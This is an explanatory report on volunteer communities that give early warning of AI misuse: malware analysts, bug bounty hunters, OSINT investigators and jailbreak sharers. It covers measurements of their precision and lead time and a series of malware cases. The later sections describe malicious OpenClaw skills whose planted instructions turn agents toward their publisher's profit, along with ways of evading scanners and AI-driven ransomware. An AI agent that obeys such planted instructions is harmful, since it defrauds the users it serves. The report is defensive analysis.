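# Volunteer and Amateur Communities as Early Warning of AI Misuse

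## What these communities are and how an early warning is judged

AI misuse means using an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do harm, for example by writing malware, running scams or making sexual images of someone without consent. AI companies look for misuse on their own services, and governments look for it through police, intelligence agencies and regulators. People outside these organizations also come across it. Some collect malware in their spare time, and others hunt for software flaws in return for rewards, trace fake news sites through public records, or try to get chatbots to ignore their safeguards for fun. A report from one of these people is an early warning if it identifies a danger before the responsible company or authority knows of it.

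Four communities are well placed to give such warnings: volunteer malware analysts, bug bounty hunters, open-source investigators and people who share jailbreaks.

### Who takes part

Volunteer malware analysts examine malicious files and trace the servers behind them. A common first step is to upload a suspicious file or link to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service where anyone can see the verdicts of dozens of security scanners. Many analysts also contribute to abuse.ch, a group of shared databases whose operators rely on volunteers' time and expertise, according to abuse.ch's *FIGHTING MALWARE AND BOTNETS*. The databases include MalwareBazaar for malware samples, URLhaus for links that spread malware, YARAify for rules that recognise it, and ThreatFox for indicators of compromise. These indicators are technical traces of an attack, such as a domain name or a file's fingerprint, that defenders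 can block. Analysts used to post many of them on GitHub or Twitter, where they were slow to find and often impossible to search for automatically, according to PortSwigger's *OSINT resource used to share C2 servers, payloads, and other IoCs*.

These volunteers earn recognition instead of money. In July, abuse.ch (2026) announced public profiles, badges and a leaderboard for contributors. Its *about the community hub* lists badges that start at 10 submissions and go past 100,000, and others for monthly streaks and for malicious links that go offline. The leaderboard ranks people by how much they submitted in the past 30 days, and nothing in the scheme rewards being the first to report something. Spamhaus, which sells a version of the data to companies, puts the user community at 15,000.

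A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Hunters often work through platforms that connect them with companies. One platform, HackerOne (2026), counted 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payments between July 2025 and June 2026. The staff who receive reports triage them, sorting real from unreal and urgent from minor. Valid reports about AI systems grew 222% in two years, but not all of them concern misuse. Reports of leaked system prompts (a developer's hidden instructions to a model) rose 557%, and such a leak may not help anyone do harm. Hunting has long been a sideline for most hunters. In *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), 82% hacked part-time and 55% were under 25.

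Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is investigation using publicly available material such as posts, images, company registers and web records. Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, has a formal volunteer community made up of professionals and enthusiasts, who are admitted in cohorts. Bellingcat's *Update on our Volunteer Community* (2026) reports more than 100 active members. Newcomers don't have to be experts, but Bellingcat wants people who can work without step-by-step guidance. The group also has a much more loosely organised community on the chat platform Discord, whose manager told Nieman Lab that it had 15,000 members at the end of 2022. Investigators of this kind work with material that has already reached the public, and try to find out, for example, where a photograph came from, who owns a news site, or why dozens of accounts posted the same sentence.

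A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. People who share jailbreaks mostly do so publicly. The best-known of them, a pseudonymous prompter called Pliny, founded the Discord server BASI in May 2023, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. Pillar Security, a vendor of AI security tools, lists BASI among the top communities, along with two other Discord servers and two Reddit forums. Reddit banned one of those forums, ChatGPTJailbreak, in December 2025, so any laboratory that read it to learn of new techniques lost that source. PiunikaWeb (2025), which reported the ban, also reported that the social network X would forbid jailbreaking in its terms of service from 15 January 2026.

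Ordinary users jailbreak chatbots about equally often for entertainment, to explore the chatbots' limits and to get specific information, according to *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). Criminals also want jailbreaks. In *AI in the underground*, researchers at the security company Sophos describe forum members swapping prompt templates and, increasingly since January 2026, advertising for specialists who can use AI for them.

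The word "amateur" fits few of these people well, and it is more useful to know who employed them and who paid for their findings than to decide whether they count as amateurs. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed early jailbreakers whose jobs ranged from inventory at a weed farm to senior research posts, and whose employers included Google and Microsoft. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later recruited outsiders to attack a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), applicants could describe themselves as newcomers, as part-timers or hobbyists, or as full-time bug bounty hunters. A finder can also be an offender. One extortionist in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claimed to have collected legitimate bounties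 of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted.

### Sightings of misuse and reports of weaknesses

A sighting of misuse is a report that someone is already using AI to do harm, such as an analyst's finding that criminals are spreading malicious add-ons for AI agents. A report of a weakness is a report that someone could get an AI system to help with harm, whether or not anyone has done so. A report of a new jailbreak counts, even if its finder used it only to make a chatbot write explicit song lyrics.

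Malware analysts and open-source investigators mostly supply sightings, because they start from files, accounts and images already in circulation. Bug bounty hunters and jailbreak sharers start from the AI system itself and mostly supply reports of weaknesses. Some material, such as a jailbreak for sale on a criminal forum, shows a possible weakness and also hints at misuse. It is only a hint because the seller's claims may not be true. Sophos did not validate the abilities that sellers claimed for their AI tools, and its researchers think many of the claims serve as marketing.

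The distinction matters because the two kinds of report can fail in different ways. A sighting can come only after the misuse has begun, though it may still reach the company early, while a report of a weakness can come months before any harm, and the harm may never follow. A laboratory can test a jailbreak by running it, but confirming a sighting requires showing that a real offender used AI, and finished text or code often bears no reliable mark of where it came from. Malware analysts also sometimes find a proof of concept, which is working code written to show that an attack is possible, not to carry it out. Without its context, such a file looks just like a sighting.

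Finders also publish the two kinds differently. A malware analyst usually wants to publish an indicator at once so that defenders can block it. For a weakness, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the responsible party first and publishes after it has had time to fix the flaw. A finder's willingness to do that depends partly on safe harbor, a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules.

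### What laboratories can see for themselves

The value of an outside warning depends on what the laboratory would have found without it. Laboratories use safety classifiers to screen requests and answers, and they monitor accounts for suspicious patterns that no single request would reveal. Threat-intelligence teams then investigate. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes leads coming from the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Anthropic's investigators work out what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts and use what they have learned to improve the classifiers.

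This position gives a laboratory an advantage over a social media company, which usually sees an influence operation once the posts are circulating. Anthropic may see it while the operators are still choosing targets and drafting. In September 2026, Anthropic described nine influence operations, seven of which it had found through its own work. The other two investigations began with tips. One tip came from OpenAI, and the other, about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, came from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, open-source investigators who study Russia's Wagner Group. Seven in nine is a poor guide to the general rate, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases for publication and could not include any that everybody missed.

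Much misuse also happens where AI laboratories can't see it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it on private hardware where no company monitors the requests. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform aimed at roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not stop the finished platform, which ran on local models on the customer's premises. Sophos found a member of a criminal forum recommending Metatron, a free tool for probing computer systems that works with a locally hosted model and needs no subscription. Other criminals sell access to their own services. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports on Luciferus, a subscription service that can generate malware.

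A laboratory also sees little of what its users do with a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that offenders may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's 2025 report of the same name describes an influence operation, likely of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. OpenAI could read the prompts, but detecting the videos was left to others. Theft makes misuse even harder to detect. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software call a model, and so hid among the traffic of the keys' rightful owners.

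Other harm appears only after the output has left the platform. "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live," Anthropic wrote of influence campaigns. A single operator in Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines for video streams. Anthropic's investigators found matching videos on several channels but could not establish which channels had published the full output. Investigators turn to open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting to learn what happens after publication, so outsiders' work can matter even in cases the company found alone.

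Outsiders, by contrast, see the fake news site or the malicious file but rarely the prompts behind it, so they may be unable to show which model the offender used, or that the offender used one at all.

### How to judge a warning

Lead time is the interval between an outside report and the moment when the responsible company or authority learned of the problem, or would have learned of it without the report. It is seldom easy to measure, because companies rarely publish the date on which they first noticed something. In the Central African case, Anthropic credits the tip with helping to start its review, which implies a positive lead time, but it doesn't give the tip's date, so the lead can't be calculated. Lead time also depends on which event the report is compared with. Spamhaus advertises that volunteers' detections can appear before an official antivirus signature exists. That would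 be a lead over the published signature, but antivirus companies may have known of the threat for some time before publishing one.

Precision is the share of warnings that turn out to be right. Recall is the share of real threats that the warnings caught. Suppose that a community sends a laboratory 200 warnings in a year, that 20 of them are right, each about a different threat, and that 50 real threats existed:

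- Precision = 20 right warnings ÷ 200 warnings = 10%
- Recall = 20 threats caught ÷ 50 real threats = 40%

The laboratory has dealt with 180 false alarms, and the community has missed 30 threats. If the 20 correct warnings had covered only 10 threats, each reported twice, precision would still be 10% but recall would fall to 20%.

Whether 10% precision is tolerable depends on how much work it takes to check a warning. Security leaders told HackerOne that validating a critical finding takes 30 hours on average. If each of the 200 warnings took that much staff time, the laboratory would spend 6,000 hours on them, or 300 for every threat it caught. Low precision does little damage when a script can test a batch of jailbreaks in an afternoon. Warnings that accuse a named person need to be right far more often than one time in ten.

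What counts as "right" also depends on the kind of warning. A report of a weakness is right if the laboratory can reproduce the weakness, even if no criminal ever uses it, whereas a sighting is right only if the misuse took place. A precision figure that mixes the two is hard to interpret.

Recall is the harder of the two to measure because, outside an invented example, nobody knows how many threats there were in total. Researchers can compare warnings only with threats that someone eventually discovered. This leaves out the threats that nobody discovered, so recall usually looks better than it was.

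A warning can also be correct but add nothing, because the laboratory already knew of the threat or another outsider had already reported it. Suppose the laboratory in the example already knew of 15 of the 20 threats. Precision and recall would not change, but the community would have told it about only five new threats, a tenth of the 50. Duplicates can still help by confirming a suspicion or supplying a missing name. INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, for example, sent the tip and also independently confirmed who the people in the network were.

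## What one large volunteer threat-sharing group added

*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest measurement of what volunteer warnings are worth. It tracked the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which more than 4,000 people joined in 2020 to share traces of online crime that exploited the pandemic. The Coalition was the largest volunteer group of its kind then known. The study followed the whole process: what members submitted, what the Coalition published, and whether browser makers and domain companies had already acted against the same sites. This makes it strong evidence on how volunteer warning works, whereas most accounts of volunteers who spotted a threat early describe one success and leave out the false alarms. The threats it covered were ordinary phishing sites and scams, not AI misuse.

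### How the Coalition worked

Joshua Saxe, chief scientist at Sophos, started the Coalition on the chat platform Slack on 19 March 2020, a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Anyone could join. Members said they worked for security vendors, hospitals, banks, police forces and other employers. Nobody verified this, but Krebs on Security (2020) also described the members as security professionals, so probably few were amateurs.

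The Coalition's main product was a free blocklist of malicious domains, which organisations could load into their firewalls. In May 2020 the Coalition reported that more than 60,000 IP addresses were downloading the list. Users included the Cleveland Clinic and Denver Health, according to Built In's *How the Cyber Threat Coalition Fights Pandemic-Inspired Cybercrime*. Members submitted domains mainly through a closed group on AlienVault OTX, a platform for exchanging threat data. Security companies such as Microsoft, Symantec and Cofense supplied far more data than the members did.

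From 31 March to 1 July 2020, Bouwman and colleagues downloaded the blocklist, at first once a day and later every five minutes, and collected 46,832 domains. They counted a domain as pandemic-related if its name contained any of 370 keywords in 15 languages, including misspellings such as "covld". This count is a minimum, since a fake mask shop's name may contain none of the keywords. They then compared the date each domain joined the list with the dates when existing defences acted: the companies that register domains and can switch them off, and Google Safe Browsing, which major browsers use to warn people about dangerous sites.

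In May, the researchers also visited 250 newly listed domains, most within hours of listing. They found 5 sites with pandemic-related abuse, 21 with other abuse and 3 legitimate sites. Another 71% of the sample was already unavailable, and the rest were parked or forwarded visitors elsewhere. The 3 legitimate sites were false alarms, which made up about 1% of the sample but about 10% of the 29 sites the researchers could judge as abusive or legitimate. The true false-alarm rate probably lies between the two, because many of the unavailable sites had presumably been malicious.

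### Who did the work

The Coalition admitted 738 users to its sharing group, but only 47 contributed anything, and 10 of those made 90% of the contributions. The two most active submitted on a fixed schedule and said they drew on lists of newly registered domains and security certificates, so they were searching the internet for suspicious names more than reporting threats they had come across. Members' submissions to the group made up 1.23% of the domains on the blocklist.

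Contributions are similarly concentrated on PhishTank, a free service where users submit links to suspected phishing sites and other users vote on whether each one is phishing. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, examined 200,908 links submitted between February and September 2007. Two anti-phishing organisations had supplied 62% of them, and 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes. PhishTank's published running totals are only slightly more even. The ten busiest submitters, out of 184,668 users, account for 65% of about 9 million submissions, and the ten busiest voters account for 56% of the votes.

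Regular contributors are also more accurate. Moore and Clayton found that PhishTank's voters rejected 44% of links from people who had submitted only one, against 1.2% of links from the most prolific submitters. A service that ignored newcomers would have fewer false alarms, but it would lose the 56% of one-time reports that were right.

A community that depends on a few people can lose much of its output when one of them stops, and an offender who wins the group's trust can do a lot of damage. Moore and Clayton pointed out that about 97% of PhishTank's submissions were valid, so an attacker could build a good record by voting "phish" every time and later use it to protect a fake site or discredit a real one.

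Contributions are spread across more people where reporting takes little effort. For *Canary in Twitter Mine* (2023), Nakano, Chiba and colleagues built software to find phishing reports on Twitter and ran it for three months. They identified 25 experts, who made 15,263 reports, and 9,000 non-experts, who made 17,577, or about two each. The non-experts were mostly people who had received a phishing message and posted it. Of the links they reported, 15.5% used a link-shortening service, compared with 0.6% of the experts' links. Recipients see the disguised link in a text message, while experts more often report the fake site behind it.

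### Why strict vetting discarded new finds

At first, volunteers checked the Coalition's submissions by hand. Around 12 April 2020 the administrators moved to an automated system that looked up each domain on VirusTotal and counted how many of its 84 scanners flagged the domain as malicious. What happened next depended on the count:

- With 10 or more hits, the domain went onto the blocklist.
- With at least 4 but fewer than 10, a small pool of volunteers was supposed to review it by hand.
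- With fewer than 4, the system marked it "clean" and dropped it.

Requiring ten of the 84 scanners to agree was stricter than it looks, because most of them rarely flagged anything. Only 23 recognised more than 5% of the domains on the list, so in practice a domain needed the agreement of nearly half the more active scanners. This kept false alarms low, because ten security products seldom make the same mistake about the same site.

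The system also meant that the Coalition could publish only what much of the industry already knew. If a member found a new shop selling fake vaccines and two scanners had flagged it, the system would have marked the shop as clean. Once ten scanners had flagged it, those scanners' customers would already have been protected, and the member's report would have added much less. Only 5.14% of the domains that members submitted reached the blocklist. Volunteers probably could not keep up with the domains in the middle category, so most of those likely went unpublished.

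The 5.14% figure does not show that the other 95% were real threats, because members who collect newly registered domains in bulk will pick up many harmless ones. Bouwman and colleagues hand-checked the published list but not the rejected submissions, so nobody knows how many good warnings the Coalition rejected.

The change in the list's contents is better evidence that it lost pandemic-related domains. Before the switch to automated vetting, the list was much shorter, and up to 73% of it was pandemic-related. Afterwards, the share stayed between 1.4% and 3.6%. When the administrators reset the list, they removed 1,140 domains. Of these, 826 were pandemic-related, and 474 of those 826 never came back. Over the whole period, the word "whatsapp" appeared in more listed domains than all the pandemic keywords combined.

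The Coalition's recall depends heavily on which threats one counts. In a large archive of internet traffic, Bouwman and colleagues found 610 pandemic-related domains that met the ten-scanner standard. The Coalition had listed 535 of them, a recall of 88%. But thousands more domains had between 4 and 10 scanner hits. If most of those were malicious, recall was far lower.

Looser rules also let in more false positives. The Coalition originally published an unvetted list alongside the vetted one, but dropped it to reduce them. The maintainer of *covid19 related*, a public collection of resources for people who respond to cyberattacks, removed a list taken from the Coalition's Slack for the same reason. For comparison, Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 domains from a pandemic blocklist by the company DomainTools. That list had three times the Coalition's share of pandemic-related abuse (6% against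 2%), but 13% of its domains were legitimate, including one that belonged to a supplier of welding hardware in Wuhan.

The administrators partly worked around the problem by lowering the threshold for Cofense and other trusted companies, because Cofense had a reputation for reliable data yet its domains kept failing the ten-scanner test. They did not lower it for individual members with good records. On 11 June the Coalition introduced a Slack bot that let any member judge a domain, which could have added new domains to the list before the scanners flagged them. However, only one person needed to check each domain, and that person might be unqualified or even an offender.

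PhishTank had several people vote on whether a suspected site was really phishing, which took time. Moore and Clayton compared it with a company whose own staff checked suspected sites. When both received the same ordinary phishing link, PhishTank got it 11 minutes earlier on average. But the company confirmed these links within seconds, while PhishTank's voters confirmed them about 16 hours later.

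The Twitter data suggest that a ten-scanner rule would discard many phishing links elsewhere. Nakano and colleagues waited at least a week after collecting each link before looking it up on VirusTotal. Nine in ten links had at least one hit, but only 44.5% had five or more. Four security engineers checked the 3,472 links without a hit by hand and found that 2,635 were real phishing. Human review of new finds can be practical when each check is quick. These checks took 30 hours in total, about as long as HackerOne's customers said they needed to validate one critical security flaw.

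### Whether the warnings came early

Existing defences had already acted against 58.4% of the domains on the blocklist by the time the Coalition listed them, but against only 25.1% of the pandemic-related ones.

| | Whole blocklist | Pandemic-related domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domains listed | 46,832 | 1,229 |
| Existing defences had acted before listing | 58.4% | 25.1% |
| Google Safe Browsing flagged the domain at some point | 60.6% | 24.6% |

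When Google flagged a domain, it did so before the Coalition in 96.3% of cases. The Coalition helped mainly by listing sites that the other defences missed, which made up a larger share of the pandemic scams than of the generic phishing. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that some of the scams may have fallen outside the scope of Google's service, which concentrates on phishing, malware and unwanted software.

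The list made a real contribution by including about 920 pandemic-related domains before any of these defences had acted. This doesn't show that volunteers noticed the threats before the industry did. Nearly every domain on the list had at least four VirusTotal hits and most had ten, so security companies knew about them even if browsers and registrars had done nothing. Companies had also supplied most of the list. The result supports pooling data about a new kind of threat, whoever finds it, but is much weaker evidence of how well individuals detect one.

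Quad9 is a free service that translates domain names into internet addresses and refuses to do so for malicious sites. Before 6 May 2020, it blocked as few as 30% of the domains on the Coalition's list. After it began loading the list, it blocked almost all of them. But it had never blocked less than 70% of the pandemic-related domains, so most of what it gained was protection from generic abuse, which the Coalition had not set out to list.

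### How the activity faded

Activity on Slack peaked about a week and a half after the Coalition began. The weekly threat advisories stopped on 26 May and the online town halls after 11 June. By July, members posted fewer than ten messages a day in the public channels. The list kept growing until 6 December 2020, but with little input from the community. In February 2021 the organisers announced that the Coalition was in "low battery mode".

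Twelve weeks after its founding, the group launched its Slack bot for reviewing domains, but most of the people who might have used it had already left. Saxe said afterwards that "we didn't have the right organizational machinery to funnel that energy".

Bouwman and colleagues measured members' activity but did not measure why it fell. Volunteer fatigue is the most obvious explanation, and the organisers themselves spoke of "sacrificial" amounts of time. Members may also have left because the emergency felt less urgent, or because they saw that the Coalition published so little of what they sent. The researchers suggest that the group's growth may have discouraged sharing, since members might not want to give sensitive data to thousands of strangers, some of whom worked for competitors.

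PhishTank has lasted far longer, with a small core of heavy users and bulk submissions from organisations, but it closed registration to new users in 2020.

### What newer measurements add

Later studies have looked for early warnings on social media, where people can contribute without joining a coalition. Whether social media gives earlier warning depends on the kind of trace people share. *Discerning Reliable Cyber Threat Indicators for Timely Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) compared the date of each tweet with the date someone first submitted the same item to VirusTotal. Twitter was earlier for 78.4% of malicious links, but for only 14% of domains and 1.2% of IP addresses. VirusTotal was earlier for 97.2% of file fingerprints, probably because analysts who find a suspicious file upload it there before posting about it.

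The most recent large measurement is less favourable to social media. *TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026) used language models to read 873,973 posts from X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord between 16 March and 16 April 2026. The system grouped posts about the same attack and looked up technical records. It wrote a report only if two models from different companies agreed that the evidence was good enough. It produced 8,288 reports and cost about $37 a day.

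The researchers then compared these reports with six public threat feeds. When an indicator appeared in both, their system had it first in only 18.7% of cases. Against PhishTank, it was first in 31.3% of cases, by an average of 72 hours. That average covers only the cases where social media was first, so it is not the lead that a typical post would give. The system also caught 45 software vulnerabilities that appeared on the US government's list of flaws under active attack. It caught 8 of them before the government listed them, one by 13.4 days.

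PhishTank is also a weak benchmark. According to *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), it listed phishing domains a median of 4.4 days after the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. That comparison starts from domains the industry group had already detected, so it is a poor guide to any that PhishTank's users found first.

As with the Coalition, social media was more useful for covering threats that other sources missed than for speed. Each public feed lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the indicators. To test whether the missing indicators were wrong, two security engineers checked 500 reports that matched none of the feeds and 500 that matched at least one. They judged 1.8% of the unmatched reports to be false alarms, compared with 2.2% of the matched ones.

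The system still discarded some real threats. The engineers checked 1,000 of the 172,683 groups of posts it had discarded as unimportant and found 6 real threats. At that rate, the system may have missed around 1,000 threats while reporting about 8,000, though the sample is small enough that the true number could be anywhere from a few hundred to nearly 2,000. The engineers also checked 1,000 reports that the two models had rejected at a later stage for weak evidence, and found 9 real threats. Six of these were emerging threats that did not yet have enough corroboration.

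In one case from the month, users of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, reported on Reddit that someone had stolen their API keys. On X, others warned of attacks on Langflow installations that exposed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud service. Nakano and colleagues' system connected the two sets of posts and identified the flaw 1.9 days before the US government listed it as under attack. The posts were about theft, which can lead to AI misuse but isn't misuse in itself. The victims didn't need to know anything about AI abuse to supply the useful part of the warning.

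### What carries over to AI misuse

A laboratory should expect most useful reports to come from a few people. The size of a Discord server is a poor measure of how much warning its members will provide, and the laboratory probably gains more by keeping in touch with a dozen regular reporters. It still needs a way to hear from strangers, as the Twitter data show, because someone who reports only once may be the victim.

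Strict vetting conflicts less with novelty when volunteers report weaknesses, because a laboratory can test a jailbreak itself without needing ten other organisations to agree that it works. Sightings of misuse are harder to verify. If a laboratory waits for several security companies to confirm that criminals are using its model, it will repeat the Coalition's mistake. Unlike the Coalition, it has usage records that its staff can search for a domain or phrase from a volunteer's tip, but these help only if the offender used that laboratory's service.

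Publishing everything is less useful against AI misuse. Anyone who loads a list of malicious domains is protected immediately, but only the AI lab can close an account or retrain the safety classifier on its own service. Publishing a working jailbreak also lets offenders use it until the lab responds.

The 25.1% and 58.4% figures also don't provide an estimate for AI. Bouwman and colleagues could calculate them because outsiders can see when a registrar switches off a domain or Google flags it, but they rarely learn when an AI lab first noticed an abusive account.

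The Coalition's decline matters most for planning because volunteers are likely to be most active just after a new threat appears. A laboratory that waits until then to design its process for reviewing reports may not finish before they leave. The process also has to be fast enough to keep good reporters, which is harder now that AI-written reports are adding to the queue.

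## Malware cases: who saw the AI threat first

Malware that involves AI has a much shorter history than the ordinary phishing sites the Coalition's members were chasing. Only a few cases are documented well enough to show who raised the alarm, what they had noticed and whether anyone acted on it. The best-documented case involves malicious add-ons for an AI agent called OpenClaw. Several outsiders reported these add-ons within days of each other in early 2026.

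### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that the software engineer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's computer, takes requests through apps such as Telegram, and can run commands and change files. Users extend it with add-ons called skills, small packages built around a file of plain-language instructions for the agent. Most users find skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace.

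One early warning about ClawHub came from Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing firm Dvuln, who reported a weakness in it. In late January 2026 he uploaded an add-on with a harmless backdoor. He wrote a script that added about 4,000 fake downloads to the count ClawHub displayed for the add-on, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. Developers in seven countries then downloaded it, The Stack reported. Anyone who used it saw a message announcing a harmless hack.

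Criminals began uploading malicious add-ons at about the same time as O'Reilly's demonstration, and it isn't clear which came first. The demonstration does seem to have encouraged others to look for malicious add-ons. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) mentions O'Reilly's findings as background to its own search. OpenSourceMalware is a community database of malicious software packages, and its team found a malicious add-on within minutes of starting to search ClawHub.

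Most of the malicious add-ons posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency. The early ones came with 500 to 700 lines of convincing documentation, with repeated warnings that the add-on needed an extra program. Mac users typically had to paste in a command, which downloaded a familiar kind of malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys. The criminals exploited the popularity of AI agents and ClawHub's lack of review more than the abilities of any AI model.

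| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27–29 January | Criminals upload the first known malicious add-ons |
| 31 January–2 February | A much larger batch follows, mostly from one account |
| 1 February | OpenSourceMalware and the security company Koi publish separate reports |
| 2 February | VirusTotal publishes its own analysis |
| 2–3 February | ClawHub adds a way for users to report add-ons |
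| 4 February | ThaiCERT, a national agency in Thailand, relays the warning |
| By 9 February | ClawHub starts scanning add-ons with VirusTotal |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026) dates OpenSourceMalware's report to 1 February. SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills* gives the same date for Koi's report, so neither was clearly first. These public warnings came about five days after the first malicious upload, while criminals were still uploading a larger batch. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) credits security researchers with the discovery.

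An ordinary user may have spotted the threat first. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* mentions a user who found a malicious add-on that had reached ClawHub's front page and described its request to run a command. The article gives no date for this.

OpenSourceMalware's team read the add-ons' instructions, looking for tricks they knew from other software repositories, while Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 add-ons then on ClawHub. They judged 341 to be malicious and tied 335 of those to a single campaign. The other six included a weather tool that sent the user's credentials elsewhere. A search for the main campaign's tricks could easily have missed it.

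VirusTotal used a language model to summarise what each add-on would do, and its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) traced 314 malicious add-ons to one account. No antivirus scanner flagged the add-on in its published example, because the file contained almost no code and just told users to download a program from elsewhere. The Coalition's vetting rule would also have marked it as clean.

The counts vary widely:

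- OpenSourceMalware counted 386 malicious add-ons, but its report gives this figure both as the total and as the size of the second batch. The total also includes at least one add-on that the same report marks as not malicious.
- Koi's 341 made up 12% of the marketplace. By 16 February, Koi (2026) had raised its count to 824, which was under 8% of a much larger marketplace.
- The security company Bitdefender put the share at about 17% of the add-ons it analysed.
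- *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, judged 49 of 2,556 add-ons likely to be malicious, or about 2%.

Some of the gap may come from timing, since ClawHub's contents changed daily, and some from what each auditor counted as malicious. No one can say how precise any of these warnings were without a common, hand-checked list.

The number of victims is also unknown. OpenSourceMalware reported almost 7,000 downloads for the busiest account, but O'Reilly had just shown that anyone could fake thousands of downloads with a simple script.

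### How OpenSourceMalware is run

Paul McCarty, the founder of OpenSourceMalware, is a security professional, although the project looks like a volunteer effort. His day job is head of research at the security company Safety, according to AusCERT's *Paul McCarty*. He told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that he built the first version in a morning because existing databases recorded that a package was malicious but rarely what it did. A company whose developer has installed a malicious package needs to know whether the package mined cryptocurrency or stole the company's passwords. The data is free within limits, and McCarty plans to build a business around part of the project.

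Any registered user can submit a report, and selected members and maintainers review reports before publishing them. McCarty said he logs in each morning in Australia and checks what people contributed overnight. Members can also add details to existing entries, such as new server addresses. Contributors earn recognition for reports that pass review, as they do at abuse.ch.

It is unclear how much community members contributed to the OpenClaw discovery. In its first report, OpenSourceMalware credited its "team" and didn't specify which finds, if any, came from outside contributors. A later OpenSourceMalware report, *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight*, includes one clear contribution from a community member named Thijs, who found a website imitating OpenClaw's. The site's downloads were still harmless, but the team expected that to change. Much of OpenSourceMalware's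 later coverage comes from software that scans ClawHub daily, and by April its database held almost 1,000 malicious add-ons. The evidence points to a small professional team with community help, and is too thin to show that a large group of amateurs spotted the threat.

Publishing also brings in new evidence. McCarty said that after he describes a piece of malware, people whose companies were hit by it contact him by email, on LinkedIn or on Reddit, and some can tell him how the infection began. Several victims traced an infection to an app for cheating in coding interviews. People may share these details with a researcher they trust long before they would publish them.

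OpenSourceMalware's *Community guidelines* ask members to report a threat to the platform before publishing it, but allow immediate disclosure of packages that criminals created, since there is no reason to give criminals time for a fix.

### What ClawHub did with the warnings

McCarty's team contacted ClawHub's administrators and Steinberger several times by email, Bluesky and X. Steinberger eventually replied that he was too busy to deal with the problem. OpenClaw was a hobby project, and he had already complained on X that security researchers were demanding bounties when its sponsors' money could barely buy a Mac Mini. The outsiders found the problem before the marketplace did, and its add-ons showed no sign of security scanning, but at first hardly anyone was available to act on their findings.

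The response sped up once the reports were public. ClawHub introduced its user-reporting feature on 2 or 3 February, according to Secure Blink (2026), a security vendor. O'Reilly volunteered to help and became the project's lead security adviser. Underhill reported on 9 February that ClawHub had added VirusTotal scanning after the reports of malicious add-ons (*OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, 2026). ClawHub automatically approves an add-on if VirusTotal's language model classifies it as benign, attaches a warning if suspicious, and blocks it if malicious. OpenClaw acknowledged that scanning would miss some attacks, including harmful instructions written in plain language.

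Criminals adapted within days. OpenSourceMalware found 40 add-ons that passed the scans because their files contained nothing malicious and only sent users to a convincing fake website for a "required" tool. The hosting company Vercel worked with OpenSourceMalware to take the site offline by 9 February. But when ClawHub removed an add-on from its marketplace, a copy stayed in its public code repository. In April McCarty said other marketplaces were still copying malicious add-ons from there.

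Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious add-ons that nobody had blocked. One carried 22 megabytes of padding, enough to exceed the size limit of many scanners. The software company JFrog had publicly warned about this add-on in March, but about two months later, in mid-May, users could still download it and VirusTotal still rated it clean. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

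Two of the five misused the agent itself. One contained instructions to recommend financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its publisher's wallet so that he could buy a new token cheaply before the agents' coordinated activity attracted outside buyers. Neither needed to install password-stealing malware, and to find them someone had to work out who profited from the instructions.

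### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it described as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Its researchers had found samples on VirusTotal. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. PromptLock sent prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which wrote scripts to search the victim's files, copy some of them and encrypt them, rather than carrying a complete set of attack scripts itself.

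Researchers at New York University then identified PromptLock as a prototype they had built for an academic study, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing without saying that it came from academic research.

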